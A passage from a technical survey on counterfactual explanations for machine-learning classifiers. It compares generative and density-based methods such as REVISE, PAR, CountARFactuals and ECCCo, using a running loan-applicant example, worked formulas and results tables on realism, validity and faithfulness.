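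The methods that don't query the classifier for each explanation are fast, and an outside company could run them without access to the bank's system. But they can return a counterfactual that the bank would refuse, with no warning to the applicant. This can't happen with C-CHVAE and MCCE because they test every candidate before returning one. For FlowCF, DiCoFlex and CounterFlow, a single query to the classifier afterwards would detect the error.

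## Why generated counterfactuals can still leave the data

A generative model trained on real records is likely to produce realistic counterfactuals, but it can still produce implausible ones. Its decoder can generate records that fall in the gaps between groups of real ones, and a search can reach latent codes where the decoder has to extrapolate. The model's density estimates can also be wrong, especially for groups with few records. No check for implausibility is as simple as the check for validity, which takes one query to the classifier.

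### Gaps between clusters

Suppose a feature is always close to −3 or close to 3, with half of the records in each cluster. A VAE with one latent coordinate draws its codes $z$ from a standard normal distribution, and the decoder has to turn half of them into values near −3 and half into values near 3. This function does it fairly well:

$$x=3\tanh(5z)$$

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so most negative codes decode to almost −3 and most positive ones to almost 3. About 68% of samples lie within 0.1 of −3 or 3.

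But a continuous function can't get from −3 to 3 without passing through every value in between. The decoded value lies between −2 and 2 whenever $|\tanh(5z)|<2/3$, which gives

$$|z|<\tfrac{1}{5}\,\mathrm{artanh}\big(\tfrac{2}{3}\big)\approx 0.161,\qquad P(|z|<0.161)\approx 0.13$$

About 13% of samples therefore fall where there are no real records. A steeper decoder, such as $3\tanh(64z)$, would reduce the share to 1%, but VAE training discourages such a sudden jump in the decoder's output. Training packs the codes together and adds noise to them, so near the jump a little noise can turn a record from one cluster into a record from the other.

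Normalizing flows are continuous too, so they have the same limitation. In *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) trained a flow on points from a curved sheet with a hole in the middle. The flow reproduced the hole poorly, and when they searched its latent space for counterfactuals, the paths ran straight across the hole.

### Stopping at the first flip

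Random sampling puts 13% of points in the gap, but a search for a counterfactual can put all of them there. If the classifier's boundary is at 0 and the factual instance is at −2.99, with code −0.64, a search that raises the code in steps of 0.01 and stops when the predicted class first changes returns a value between 0 and 0.15. The search ends in the gap for any step shorter than 0.161. REVISE also stops at the first change of class, and C-CHVAE does much the same when its shells are thin.

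Drawing more samples and keeping the nearest valid one makes an unrealistic result more likely. Each sample from this decoder has a 6.4% chance of landing in the gap between 0 and 2, and any sample that does is closer to the input than every sample from the real cluster. The chosen counterfactual therefore lies in the gap 48% of the time with 10 samples and 99.9% of the time with 100.

Choosing the nearest valid point selects unlikely samples, and it would do so even with a much better decoder. The decoder's density is 0.027 at 0 and 0.37 at 2.9, so it correctly assigns low density to the middle of the gap.

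PPCEF sets an explicit density threshold, requiring the counterfactual to reach the median density of the target class. Under this threshold, the nearest acceptable point is 2.993. It is typical of the class but 5.98 from the factual instance, twice as far as the first point where the prediction flips.

Real decision boundaries sometimes run through regions that contain data rather than through a gap. Jiang and colleagues measured the LOF of every point on LAPACE's paths for two datasets, one on home-equity credit and one on wine quality. The scores stayed close to 1 throughout, including around the point where the decision flipped. The classifiers for these datasets were only 73% to 77% accurate, which suggests that the classes overlap and that real records lie on both sides of the boundary.

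Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, studied the stopping rule without a decoder. They used pretrained networks to turn images and texts into vectors, trained a linear classifier on the vectors, and moved each vector by gradient steps until its predicted label changed. They called a flip "unsupported" if the vector ended too far from real examples of the target class. Some flips were unsupported, but models with more flips also tended to have more supported ones, so crossing the boundary often brought the vector near real data. Supported flips were harder to reach on chest X-rays.

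How often the search succeeded also depended on where the classifier put its boundary. On handwritten digits, the rate at which the search could flip a label differed by 65 percentage points between two models whose accuracy differed by one point. Gemou and colleagues then kept the vectors fixed and retrained only the linear classifier from different starting values. Accuracy hardly changed, but the flip rate varied substantially.

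To address this, they added a penalty for distance from the nearest examples of the target class. In one search from an 8 to a 3, the ordinary version stopped at a distance of 11.32 from those examples without changing the label, while the new version changed the label and ended at a distance of 6.06. They also adjusted the step size and search radius to the data, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

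### Latent codes far from the training data

A decoder learns only from the codes of its training records, so it extrapolates at other codes. The earlier loan decoder returns its single code as both income and savings, which preserves the correlation between them at any code. But if the search overshoots to a code of 6, the decoder produces an applicant whose income and savings are both six standard deviations above average.

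Pegios and colleagues make such movements expensive. Their decoder outputs an average $\mu(z)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(z)$, which they construct so that it is small near the training codes and grows with the distance from them. They then measure a latent step by how much it changes these two outputs, using the matrix

$$M(z)=J_\mu(z)^{\top}J_\mu(z)+J_\sigma(z)^{\top}J_\sigma(z)$$

where $J_\mu$ and $J_\sigma$ contain the rates at which the average and the uncertainty change with each latent coordinate. This is a Riemannian metric, a rule for measuring length that varies from place to place. The search follows the classifier's gradient after correcting it for these lengths:

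$$z'=z-\eta\,\frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert},\qquad r=M(z)^{-1}\,\nabla_z\,\ell$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, which falls as the classifier's prediction moves towards the target class, and $\eta$ is the step length. Suppose an uncorrected gradient step would move equally along two coordinates, and $M$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 9 because the second coordinate leads away from the training codes. The corrected direction is (0.99, 0.11), so the search moves almost entirely along the first coordinate.

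This lets a path go around a hole, as it did when Pegios and colleagues used a VAE with this metric on the curved sheet. It can't help when there is no way around. In the example with clusters at −3 and 3, a path can only go left or right, and the correction changes neither the direction nor the length of a step.

Pegios and colleagues compared the corrected search with an ordinary one on the Adult census data and on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting financial distress. Both searches used the same VAE with five latent coordinates and ran for a fixed number of steps:

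| Data and steps | Ordinary search: distance to nearest training record | Ordinary search: flipped | Riemannian search: distance to nearest training record | Riemannian search: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 50 | 0.20 | 99% | 0.04 | 70% |
| Adult, 100 | 0.33 | 99% | 0.06 | 96% |
| Adult, 150 | 0.41 | 99% | 0.05 | 97% |
| Give Me Some Credit, 50 | 0.024 | 100% | 0.019 | 89% |
| Give Me Some Credit, 150 | 0.026 | 100% | 0.024 | 93% |

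The distances cover only valid counterfactuals. At 50 steps the Riemannian search had flipped only the easier cases, so its distances look better than they should. At 150 steps on Adult, the flip rates are nearly equal and the difference in distance is still large. On the credit data the gain is small, and 7% of people get no valid counterfactual.

The test also puts the ordinary search at a disadvantage because the search continues after the prediction flips. Each step has length 0.1, so 150 steps can cover up to 15 units, while a random code from a five-dimensional standard normal distribution lies only about 2 units from the centre. Adding a distance penalty like the one in REVISE reduced the ordinary search's figure on Adult from 0.41 to 0.14, compared with 0.09 for the Riemannian search with the same penalty. Pegios and colleagues also compared the first point on each path that reached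 a given level of confidence. The Riemannian points were again closer to the data, although the search needed more steps to reach them.

The method depends on the uncertainty estimate $\sigma$, which must increase with distance from the training codes for the metric to show where the data end. According to Pegios and colleagues, existing ways of making this estimate reliable work only in low-dimensional latent spaces.

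### Latent paths between images

Image generators have many more latent coordinates, and the same correction is not enough for them. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested several searches with StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic images. When they drew a straight line between the latent codes of two real images, the images generated from the middle of the line had warped shapes, deformed textures and features of both classes.

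Their own method, PCG, starts with a path from the input to a real image of the target class. It bends the path to keep the changes between successive images small, and measures those changes with a network trained to resist adversarial examples. Such a network reacts less to pixel changes that people don't notice. PCG then moves the far end of the path back towards the input, as long as the classifier still assigns it to the target class.

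The table gives results for photographs of animal faces. The realism score compares generated images with real ones using features from another adversarially trained network, and lower scores are better. The margin is positive if the counterfactual lies among real images of the target class.

| Method | Realism score | Margin | Pixel distance from the input | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 50.1 | −0.48 | 0.73 | 98% |
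| Latent gradient search, no distance term | 46.7 | −0.14 | 1.49 | 92% |
| Riemannian search, pixel metric | 37.8 | 0.03 | 1.32 | 96% |
| Riemannian search, classifier metric | 28.3 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 94% |
| PCG | 9.1 | 0.74 | 1.14 | 95% |

REVISE has the smallest pixel distance, the highest flip rate and the worst realism. Its negative margin means the classifier's label changed while the image stayed among images of other animal classes. PCG moves about 56% further in pixels than REVISE and flips slightly fewer decisions. Its realism advantage may be somewhat overstated, because the score relies on the same kind of robust features PCG optimises, though from a different network. PCG also needs a good generator, and training one took about 140 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

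### Errors in the density estimate

A density threshold keeps a counterfactual near the data only if the estimated density is right. The usual check is the likelihood, which is the density that the model gives to real records it was not trained on. Kapar, Koenen and Jullum (2025), in *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?*, warn that a good likelihood doesn't necessarily mean good samples. A mixture shows why. Take a perfect model with density $p$ and replace 99% of its samples with noise of density $q$:

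$$\log\big(0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)\big)\;\geq\;\log p(x)-4.61$$

The log-likelihood of a record falls by at most 4.61, even though 99 out of 100 samples are now useless. A drop of 4.61 is easy to overlook for an image with hundreds of pixels, where log-likelihoods can reach hundreds or thousands.

Models can also give high densities to data unlike anything they were trained on. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained flows and other generative models on small photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2018). The models gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to photographs like those in their training data.

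A normal distribution behaves in a similar way when there are many features. For $D$ independent standardised features, the log density is

$$\log p(x)=-\tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2$$

In a typical sample, $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is close to the number of features, $D$. With 784 features, images with half the usual variance have a squared length of about 392. Their log density is about 196 higher than that of a typical sample, yet the model would practically never generate one. The average image, with every feature at 0, has a log density 392 higher than a typical sample, so it passes any minimum density threshold.

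With two features, the average point scores only 1 higher than a typical one, and an applicant with average income and savings is an ordinary person. Density thresholds are therefore safer for tables with few features than for images. For images, a method could also set an upper limit to reject suspiciously high densities.

Densities from different models are comparable only if the features are in the same units. For example, recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars raises every log density by 6.9, even though the incomes are the same.

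### Exact likelihoods in PAR

Like a normalizing flow, a sum-product network calculates the density under the model exactly. It starts with simple distributions for single features. Product nodes multiply the distributions of separate features, and sum nodes take weighted averages of the results. For example, a small network for loan data could average two groups of equal size. In one group, income and savings are each high with probability 0.9, and in the other each is low with probability 0.9. The probability of high income with high savings is then

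$$0.5\times0.9\times0.9+0.5\times0.1\times0.1=0.41$$

and the probability of high income with low savings is 0.09. Treating the features as independent would give 0.25 for both. The calculation is exact for the network, but a network that fits the data badly still gives the wrong density.

Sabu, S and Krishnan (2026), in *PAR*, use one such network for accepted records and another for refused ones. They look for the most likely accepted record that the classifier approves, subject to limits on what may change:

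$$\max_{x}\;\log p^{+}(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x)=1,\;\; x\in\mathcal F(x^-)$$

Here $p^+$ is the density of accepted records and $\mathcal F(x^-)$ contains the permitted changes to the refused record $x^-$. Solving this separately for each person is slow, so a trained neural network approximates the answer in one pass. A short local search then repairs invalid answers and undoes unnecessary changes.

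The separate validity term in PAR's training objective is necessary because a record can be typical of accepted people and still be refused. Without this term, 87% of the counterfactuals on Adult were still valid, but only 5% were on German credit data and 18% on Give Me Some Credit.

Sabu and colleagues compared PAR with LiCE, an earlier method that also uses a sum-product network but solves an optimisation problem for each person. On Adult, PAR's counterfactuals were nearly four times as far from the input as LiCE's (6.43 against 1.68). On the German data, they were about 13 times as far (6.00 against 0.47) and changed 3.6 features instead of 1.2. Both methods use the same type of density model, so exact likelihoods alone don't explain the difference. PAR's counterfactuals are farther away because it searches for the most likely record and replaces the individual optimisation with a quick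 approximation. PAR took about one second per person on Adult, compared with 18 for LiCE. It also found valid counterfactuals for 99% of people on Give Me Some Credit, compared with 6% for LiCE.

PAR also reports better likelihoods than LiCE, but the figures are not comparable because PAR first sorts numerical values into bins, and both its likelihoods and its classifier apply to the binned data. Its counterfactuals therefore give a range, such as an income between two amounts. If the bank's real classifier uses exact incomes, it may still reject applicants in part of that range.

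### Adversarial random forests

Decision trees avoid the problem of the continuous decoder, because they can split the data at a gap and give the two sides unrelated values. Dandl, Blesch and colleagues (2024), in *CountARFactuals*, build counterfactuals with an adversarial random forest, which they train in rounds:

1. Create synthetic records by drawing each feature separately, which destroys the correlations.
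2. Train a random forest to distinguish real records from synthetic ones.
3. Create new synthetic records by drawing each feature separately within a single leaf of the forest, where the records are similar.
4. Train a new forest on these, and repeat until the forest can't tell real from synthetic.

At the end, the features are roughly independent within each leaf $l$, so the density is a weighted sum of products:

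$$\hat p(x)=\sum_{l:\,x\in X_l}\pi_l\prod_{j}\hat p_{l,j}(x_j)$$

where $X_l$ is the region that the leaf covers, $\pi_l$ is its share of the data and $\hat p_{l,j}$ is the distribution of feature $j$ inside it. This has the same form as a simple sum-product network.

Dandl and colleagues generate counterfactuals by including the classifier's prediction as an extra feature and drawing records in which that prediction has the desired value. They keep most of the person's features fixed and draw only a few that affect the prediction strongly. The forest may not have learned the classifier perfectly, so they check every candidate and drop the invalid ones.

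Another version uses the forest to improve MOC, a search method that balances validity, distance, sparsity and plausibility. MOC originally measured plausibility by the distance to the nearest real record, so a single stray record could make an implausible counterfactual look plausible, as with DACE. On artificial data with known densities, the forest's estimate had a median correlation of 0.84 with the true density, against 0.69 for the nearest-record measure.

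Both versions gave more plausible counterfactuals on average than MOC and NICE, and the version that samples directly from the forest was also the fastest method. Higher plausibility tended to come with larger changes to more features, which made the direct version worse overall on one two-dimensional dataset. Both versions return a set of candidates that balance plausibility against the size and number of changes differently, so a user who always picks the nearest candidate can still get one in a region with little data.

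### Rare groups

Training a model to maximise average likelihood does little to penalise errors on small groups. If the model halves the density it assigns to a group that makes up 1% of the data, the average log-likelihood falls by only 0.007.

Kapar and colleagues looked for the resulting flaws by training a classifier to distinguish real records from synthetic ones and examining how it told them apart. On the Adult dataset, they tested TabSyn, a diffusion model for tables. It produced far too few records of people in protective services, a rare occupation. It produced about the right number of people whose occupation was unknown, but the classifier still easily identified them as synthetic, probably because their other features didn't fit. Synthetic records with the most common occupations were much harder to tell from real ones.

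One synthetic record described a 17-year-old who had left school by the eighth grade. The classifier gave it a 3.6% chance of being real. In the real data, only 0.7% of 17-year-olds have that level of education, and people with that level are 49 on average. Age and education have a correlation of 0.03 across the whole dataset but 0.54 among people aged 20 or under, so a model could reproduce the overall correlation and still generate teenagers with unrealistic levels of education.

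Kapar and colleagues then used MCCE to find small changes that would make this record pass as real. One solution raised her education by four levels. Another kept her education the same, changed her age to 22 and increased her working week from 10 hours to 25. Both also changed the census weight, the number of people the record represents.

These tests used ordinary synthetic records, so they don't show how often counterfactuals have the same flaws. The risk is greatest when a method has to keep a rare feature fixed. If an applicant in protective services asks for a counterfactual with the same occupation, the model has to draw it from a part of the data it has learned badly.

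### Rounding and categorical values

TabSyn also generated fractional education levels for some people, although the real data contain only whole numbers. Rounding fixes these values, but it can reverse the change in prediction when the counterfactual lies just past the decision boundary. A method should therefore round before it queries the classifier.

Categories are harder to round. Most neural networks represent marital status with a separate number for each option, using 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. LAPACE's decoder produces a value between 0 and 1 for each option and rounds each one separately. If the values are 0.45 for married, 0.40 for single and 0.15 for divorced, all three round to 0 and the person has no marital status. If two values are above 0.5, both round to 1 and the person has two marital statuses.

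Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their model is weaker on data with many categorical features. They trained random forests on the model's synthetic records and tested them on real ones. On the two datasets with only numerical features, accuracy was less than 3 percentage points below that of forests trained on real data. The loss was 6 to 8 points on the recidivism data, where four of the seven features are categorical, and about 13 points on Adult, where seven of the 13 features are. These datasets differ in other ways, so rounding is at most part of the explanation.

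Zhang and colleagues' diffusion method chooses the option with the largest value for each feature, which guarantees exactly one category per feature but not that the categories fit together. Suppose 40% of suitable counterfactuals are retired people with a pension, 30% are nurses with a salary and 30% are teachers with a salary. The most common occupation is "retired" and the most common source of income is a salary, so choosing each feature separately gives a retired person with a salary, a combination that none of the suitable counterfactuals has.

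PAR also chooses each feature separately, but its training discourages such mixtures. Before the final choice, its output is a set of probabilities for each feature. Sabu and colleagues score this output by the average probability that the sum-product network assigns to records drawn from it one feature at a time. In the example, the undecided output scores 0.17 because many draws combine an occupation with the wrong source of income. An output certain of "retired" and "pension" scores 0.40. A further penalty on undecided outputs also discourages these mixtures.

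## When a realistic counterfactual misdescribes the classifier

A valid, realistic counterfactual can still give a false impression of how the classifier decides. With a generative method, some changes are needed to change the classifier's prediction and others are added by the generative model, and the counterfactual alone doesn't show which are which.

### The redundant savings change

In the loan example, REVISE moves the refused applicant from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), and the lender approves. The lender still approves if savings are put back to −1, so the rise in savings came from the decoder alone.

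*CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021), a software library for comparing counterfactual methods, counts changes of this kind. A counterfactual's redundancy is the number of changed features that can each be reset on its own without changing the counterfactual's class. For a neural network on the Adult census data, REVISE averaged 8.65 redundant changes, Wachter's method 4.45 and Growing Spheres 3.77. The last figure is surprisingly high for a method that prunes. CARLA's description of Growing Spheres covers only the random search, so its version may omit the pruning.

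Redelmeier and colleagues consider redundancy the least important of the usual measures because it doesn't account for the dependence between features. Resetting features one at a time can also mislead. If the lender approved anyone whose income or savings reached 1, both changes in (1, 1) would count as redundant, yet undoing both would bring back the refusal. The redundancy count is still a reasonable sign that REVISE makes many changes that weren't needed to change the classifier's decision.

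### Moving the task of realism to another model

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) make a broader objection in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. If a classifier has learned what members of a class look like, a search that uses only the classifier should be able to find realistic counterfactuals. If it hasn't, the counterfactuals should be unrealistic, which would be a useful warning. A separate generative model can hide this warning by making the counterfactuals look realistic even when the classifier is bad.

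They illustrate this with a simple neural network that recognises handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy. Three methods changed a 9 into a 7. The result of Wachter's method was almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A method that looks for points where the classifier is confident produced something like an adversarial example. REVISE produced a much more convincing 7. The network gave all three a very high probability of being a 7, so validity can't be used to decide which best explains the network. The first two at least show that the network classifies some images as 7s that a person would not.

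Altmeyer and colleagues therefore define plausibility and faithfulness in parallel. For a target class $y^+$,

$$\text{plausible: } x'\sim p(x\mid y^+),\qquad \text{faithful: } x'\sim p_\theta(x\mid y^+)$$

A counterfactual is plausible if it could have come from the real data of the target class, and faithful if it could have come from the distribution that the classifier, with parameters $\theta$, implies for that class.

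### Sampling from a classifier

A classifier normally gives the probability of a class for an input, not the probability of an input. But a neural network first computes a score for each class, called a logit. The negative of this score can serve as an energy $\mathcal E_\theta$, which defines a distribution over inputs:

$$p_\theta(x\mid y^+)\;\propto\; e^{-\mathcal E_\theta(x\mid y^+)}$$

Inputs with a high score for the target class have low energy and count as typical of it. To draw a sample, Altmeyer and colleagues start from a random point and repeat the step

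$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\nabla_x\mathcal E_\theta(x_j\mid y^+)+\epsilon\, r_j$$

where $r_j$ is random noise. This is called Langevin sampling. The gradient pulls the point towards higher scores, and the noise keeps all the samples from ending at the same peak.

The experiments use noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, while the formula would require about 1.4 for the same step length. Reducing the noise is common practice because it makes sampling faster. But the samples then tend to gather around the highest scores instead of spreading out according to $p_\theta$.

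The definition also runs into difficulty in the loan example if the lender's score rises in proportion to income and ignores savings. Every step then raises income by the same average amount while savings drift at random, so the samples never settle. By this definition, the most faithful counterfactual would have an enormous income and arbitrary savings, while the point (1, −1), which isolates the feature that matters, would rate as much less faithful. The definition thus concerns what the classifier treats as typical of a class rather than which features decide a particular case.

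### ECCCo and the California Housing results

ECCCo, the method that Altmeyer and colleagues propose, adds the energy to an objective like Wachter's:

$$\min_{x'}\;\ell\big(f(x'),y^+\big)+\lambda_1 d(x,x')+\lambda_2\,\mathcal E_\theta(x'\mid y^+)+\lambda_3\,\Omega(x')$$

The third term favours points the classifier treats as typical of the class. The last, $\Omega$, penalises uncertainty using conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels instead of one. Conformal prediction uses held-out data to make the sets large enough to include the correct label at a chosen rate, such as 95%. A clear digit might get the set {7} and an ambiguous one {1, 7, 9}, so penalising large sets steers the search away from ambiguous inputs.

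A counterfactual's implausibility score is its average distance from real records in the target class, and its unfaithfulness score is its average distance from the classifier's own Langevin samples. Lower is better for both.

The table shows results for two classifiers on California Housing, a dataset of house prices. The MLP ensemble combines five ordinary neural networks. The JEM ensemble combines five joint energy models, which learn both to classify records and to give real records lower energy than records sampled from the model.

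| Classifier | Method | Implausibility | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP ensemble | Wachter | 1.13 | 4.04 |
| MLP ensemble | REVISE | 0.58 | 3.96 |
| MLP ensemble | ECCCo | 1.94 | 3.69 |
| JEM ensemble | Wachter | 0.99 | 1.71 |
| JEM ensemble | REVISE | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| JEM ensemble | ECCCo | 0.69 | 1.40 |

For the MLP ensemble, REVISE produced the most plausible counterfactuals, and ECCCo, which includes the classifier's energy in its objective, produced the most faithful ones. REVISE was still at least as faithful as Wachter's minimal-change method, and perhaps slightly more faithful. The result doesn't show that using a generative model makes counterfactuals less faithful than a plain minimal-change search does.

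ECCCo's lead is also modest. Its counterfactuals were 9% closer to the classifier's samples than Wachter's were, but still closer to real records than to those samples. The table covers only valid counterfactuals, which favors REVISE. With the MLP ensemble, 26% of REVISE's attempts failed to reach the target class, while the other two methods always succeeded.

With the JEM ensemble, REVISE and ECCCo were almost equally faithful, and ECCCo was nearly as plausible as REVISE without using a generative model. ECCCo's counterfactuals were also less than half as far from the original records as REVISE's. The JEM ensemble classified 86% of test records correctly, against 88% for the MLP ensemble, so it represented the data better with little loss of accuracy. On Give Me Some Credit, again with joint energy models, REVISE was more faithful than ECCCo (1.05 against 1.29, including invalid results),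 although only 60% of its counterfactuals were valid.

Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo gives plausible counterfactuals if and only if the classifier has learned plausible representations of the data, so an unrealistic counterfactual would indicate a poor classifier. This is probably too strong, because they also report that the energy term sometimes makes the search overshoot, which could produce an unrealistic example even for a good classifier. The evidence is also weaker for images. For the simple digit network, unfaithfulness ranged only from 0.243 to 0.248 across all the methods, so the measure hardly separates the kinds of image that motivated the argument.

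ECCCo's published version and the unfaithfulness measure both need gradients, so neither has been much help with random forests so far.

### Realistic changes that exploit a quirk

Staying on the data manifold doesn't solve the problem of adversarial examples either. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) points out that a classifier can have accidental local variations among realistic images too. A search for the smallest realistic change may find one of these variations and return an image that reflects it rather than the classifier's general behavior.

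*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) sets three conditions for a faithful counterfactual. It must be a realistic image, nearby realistic images must also get the target class, and the change must be nearly perpendicular to the decision boundary, with a cosine close to 1 between the change and the perpendicular direction.

These conditions can conflict, and no counterfactual for the applicant in the loan example satisfies both. The perpendicular direction is income alone. Raising only income has a cosine of 1 with that direction but produces an applicant unlike those in the data. Raising income and savings together produces a typical applicant, but the cosine is only 0.71.

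The conditions are impractical to check directly for images, so the paper uses substitutes. One is to retrain the classifier and check whether the counterfactual also flips the new classifier's decision. This should expose a flip that depends on random variation in one training run. It would not expose the redundant change to savings, since any retrained lending classifier that still relied on income would also approve (1, 1).

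### Infilling that hides important features

A generative model can also conceal a feature that does matter. Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, study a related type of explanation, which identifies the important pixels in an image by replacing some of them and measuring how much the classifier's output changes. Crude replacements, such as painting pixels in the background colour, can create images unlike any real one, and the classifier's output may change because of this. The result is false positives, pixels that seem to matter but don't.

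Generative infilling predicts the missing pixels from the rest of the image, which keeps the image realistic but can cause the opposite error. For example, suppose an approved loan applicant has income and savings of 1.5 each. To test whether income matters, a method hides it and fills in a value predicted from the applicant's savings, which is 1.35 on average. The lender still approves, so income appears irrelevant, although it is the only feature the lender uses. Setting income to the population average of 0 would have revealed its importance.

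Popescu and colleagues try to avoid both errors with knockoffs, substitute values that have the same correlations with the other features as the originals but otherwise resemble the originals as little as possible. They train a VAE on digits and build a knockoff image one pixel at a time. At each step they blank the pixel, pass the image through the VAE, and keep the reconstructed value.

On a set containing only 3s and 8s, ordinary VAE infilling often marked just a few pixels at the ends or curves of a digit, while knockoffs marked whole strokes that would have to appear or disappear to turn one digit into the other. This fits the idea that good infilling hides relevant pixels.

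The scores are less clear. Popescu and colleagues give better scores to small regions that the classifier still recognises after they are cropped and enlarged. Knockoffs scored better on average, mainly because of large gains on 0, 3 and 8, while VAE infilling was usually slightly better on the other digits. Knockoffs also failed when the substitute was a standard version of the same digit. The study is a proof of concept on one simple dataset, so it shows that the error can occur but not how common it is elsewhere.

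### Auditing images without a generator

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object that generative methods explain one black box with another. If a generated scan shows a tumour, an auditor can't easily tell whether the tumour's shape comes from the classifier, the generator's training images or the search procedure.

Their alternative changes a scan that the classifier considers healthy in four steps:

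1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier labels as diseased.
2. Look up a minimal set of pixels in that scan that is enough for the "diseased" label when the rest are blank.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy scan and move the pixel values inside it gradually towards the values in that set.
4. If the label doesn't change, try again with a larger rectangle.

In tests on 560 brain scans and 277 images of skin lesions, the method changed the classifier's predictions with smaller alterations than the generative methods did. The altered patch need not look like disease. As with the absurd examples defended earlier, it is useful because an auditor needs to know if a meaningless patch is enough for a diagnosis of "tumour".

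Small changes don't prove that a counterfactual is faithful to the classifier, though. On California Housing, Wachter's method stayed much closer to the original records than REVISE did, but was no more faithful by Altmeyer's measure. The stronger argument for Kelly's method is that an auditor can trace every change to pixels the classifier has already responded to.

### Counterfactual Training

If a classifier's faithful counterfactuals are unrealistic, another option is to change the classifier instead of the explainer. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, generate counterfactuals while a neural network is still learning and use them to correct it. Leaving out a term that keeps the energies from growing too large, the training objective is

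$$\min_\theta\;\ell(x,y)+\lambda_{\mathrm{div}}\big[\mathcal E_\theta(x^+\mid y^+)-\mathcal E_\theta(x'\mid y^+)\big]+\lambda_{\mathrm{adv}}\,\ell(x_{\mathrm{adv}},y)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second lowers the energy of a real record $x^+$ from the target class and raises the energy of the counterfactual $x'$, so the network learns to treat the real record as more typical than the counterfactual. The two effects balance once the counterfactuals resemble real records. The third term trains the network to give the original label to points from early in each counterfactual search, when every feature has changed only slightly. This makes the network less sensitive to small changes in the input.

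For the lender, training would find counterfactuals like (1, −1) and make the classifier less likely to approve them. The classifier would probably start to require some savings, so the savings change in (1, 1) would no longer be redundant. But the lender would also have changed its policy, and it might now refuse loans to the few real people with high incomes and low savings.

Altmeyer and colleagues compared the method with conventional training on nine datasets. They used ECCCo to generate the test counterfactuals and measured implausibility in two ways. One is the average distance from real records, and the other compares the counterfactuals as a group with the real records as a group. The results for the five real datasets were:

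| Dataset | Change in average distance | Change in group difference | Valid counterfactuals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | −10.7% | −63.1% | 100%, 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −10.7% | −24.8% | 100%, 94% |
| Credit-card default | −10.1% | −50.4% | 100%, 72% |
| Adult | −0.2% | −34.4% | 99%, 68% |
| Handwritten digits | −6.4% | +70.3% | 100%, 100% |

Across all nine datasets, implausibility fell by an average of 15.6% on the first measure and 25.3% on the second. The second average includes the result for digits, which is practically meaningless because its standard error is 218 percentage points. Without it, the average reduction is 37%. On artificial data with overlapping classes, implausibility rose slightly or moderately on both measures, though neither change was statistically significant.

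Validity fell because training removes easy but unrealistic ways to flip a decision, so the search more often runs out of steps. Altmeyer and colleagues expect longer searches to recover some of the loss. The networks resisted adversarial attacks much better after training. Their accuracy on ordinary test data hardly changed, except on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, where it fell substantially.

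ECCCo worked best for generating the training counterfactuals. REVISE usually brought smaller improvements and was more likely to make plausibility worse. A realistic counterfactual from REVISE gives the network little to correct, even when the network has learned something unrealistic. This is some separate evidence about faithfulness, and it supports the original argument better than the California Housing scores do because it doesn't rely on distances from Langevin samples.

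### What an applicant needs

A situation that a loan applicant can reach and the bank will approve is more useful to them than a description of the classifier. Pawelczyk and colleagues separate these two purposes in CARLA and argue that methods which ignore correlations make advice look easier to follow than it is. In their example, income depends on time in a job, so a rise in income may also mean waiting several years. A counterfactual that changes both income and time in the job reflects the effort more accurately.

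By this argument, the extra savings in (1, 1) are a forecast of what a person with a higher income is likely to save. A realistic profile may also be more likely to remain valid if the bank replaces its classifier, as unchanged real records were in Brughmans and Martens's tests.

A correlation between income and savings across people doesn't show that one person's savings will rise with their income. Suppose the applicant gets a new job and reaches an income of 1 while their savings are still at −1. The lender would approve them immediately, but someone following the counterfactual (1, 1) would spend years saving first. The lender could prevent this by resetting savings in the counterfactual to −1, querying the classifier again, and telling the applicant that the current classifier approves them with or without the extra savings.

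## What each route does with an anomalous input

The loan applicant at (−1, −1) is typical. Suppose instead that the lender refuses someone at (−1, 3), whose income is one standard deviation below average and whose savings are three above. This combination almost never occurs. The applicant's squared Mahalanobis distance from the average is 81, compared with about 1 for the applicant at (−1, −1).

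The lender still looks only at income, so the smallest change that wins approval is to raise income to 1. Anything that also makes the result more typical has to cut the savings:

| Counterfactual | What produces it | Savings cut by | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | smallest change | 0 | 24.2 |
| (1, 1.87) | smallest change that passes the 95% outlier filter | 1.13 | 6.0 |
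| (1, 1.51) | smallest change that reaches the median density of approved applicants | 1.49 | 3.0 |
| (1, 1) | the one-coordinate autoencoder | 2 | 1.1 |
| (1, 0.9) | the most typical savings for an income of 1 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The minimal-change counterfactual keeps the anomaly. It is valid and isolates the feature that matters, but only about one person in 180,000 is as unusual as the case it describes. The counterfactuals near (1, 0.9) look normal, but they read like advice to the applicant to get rid of most of their savings. They combine a change that reverses the decision with one that only makes the case typical.

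The outlier filter also cuts savings, even though it can be added to a purely random search. The unnecessary change therefore comes from requiring a typical result, whether or not a generative model produces it.

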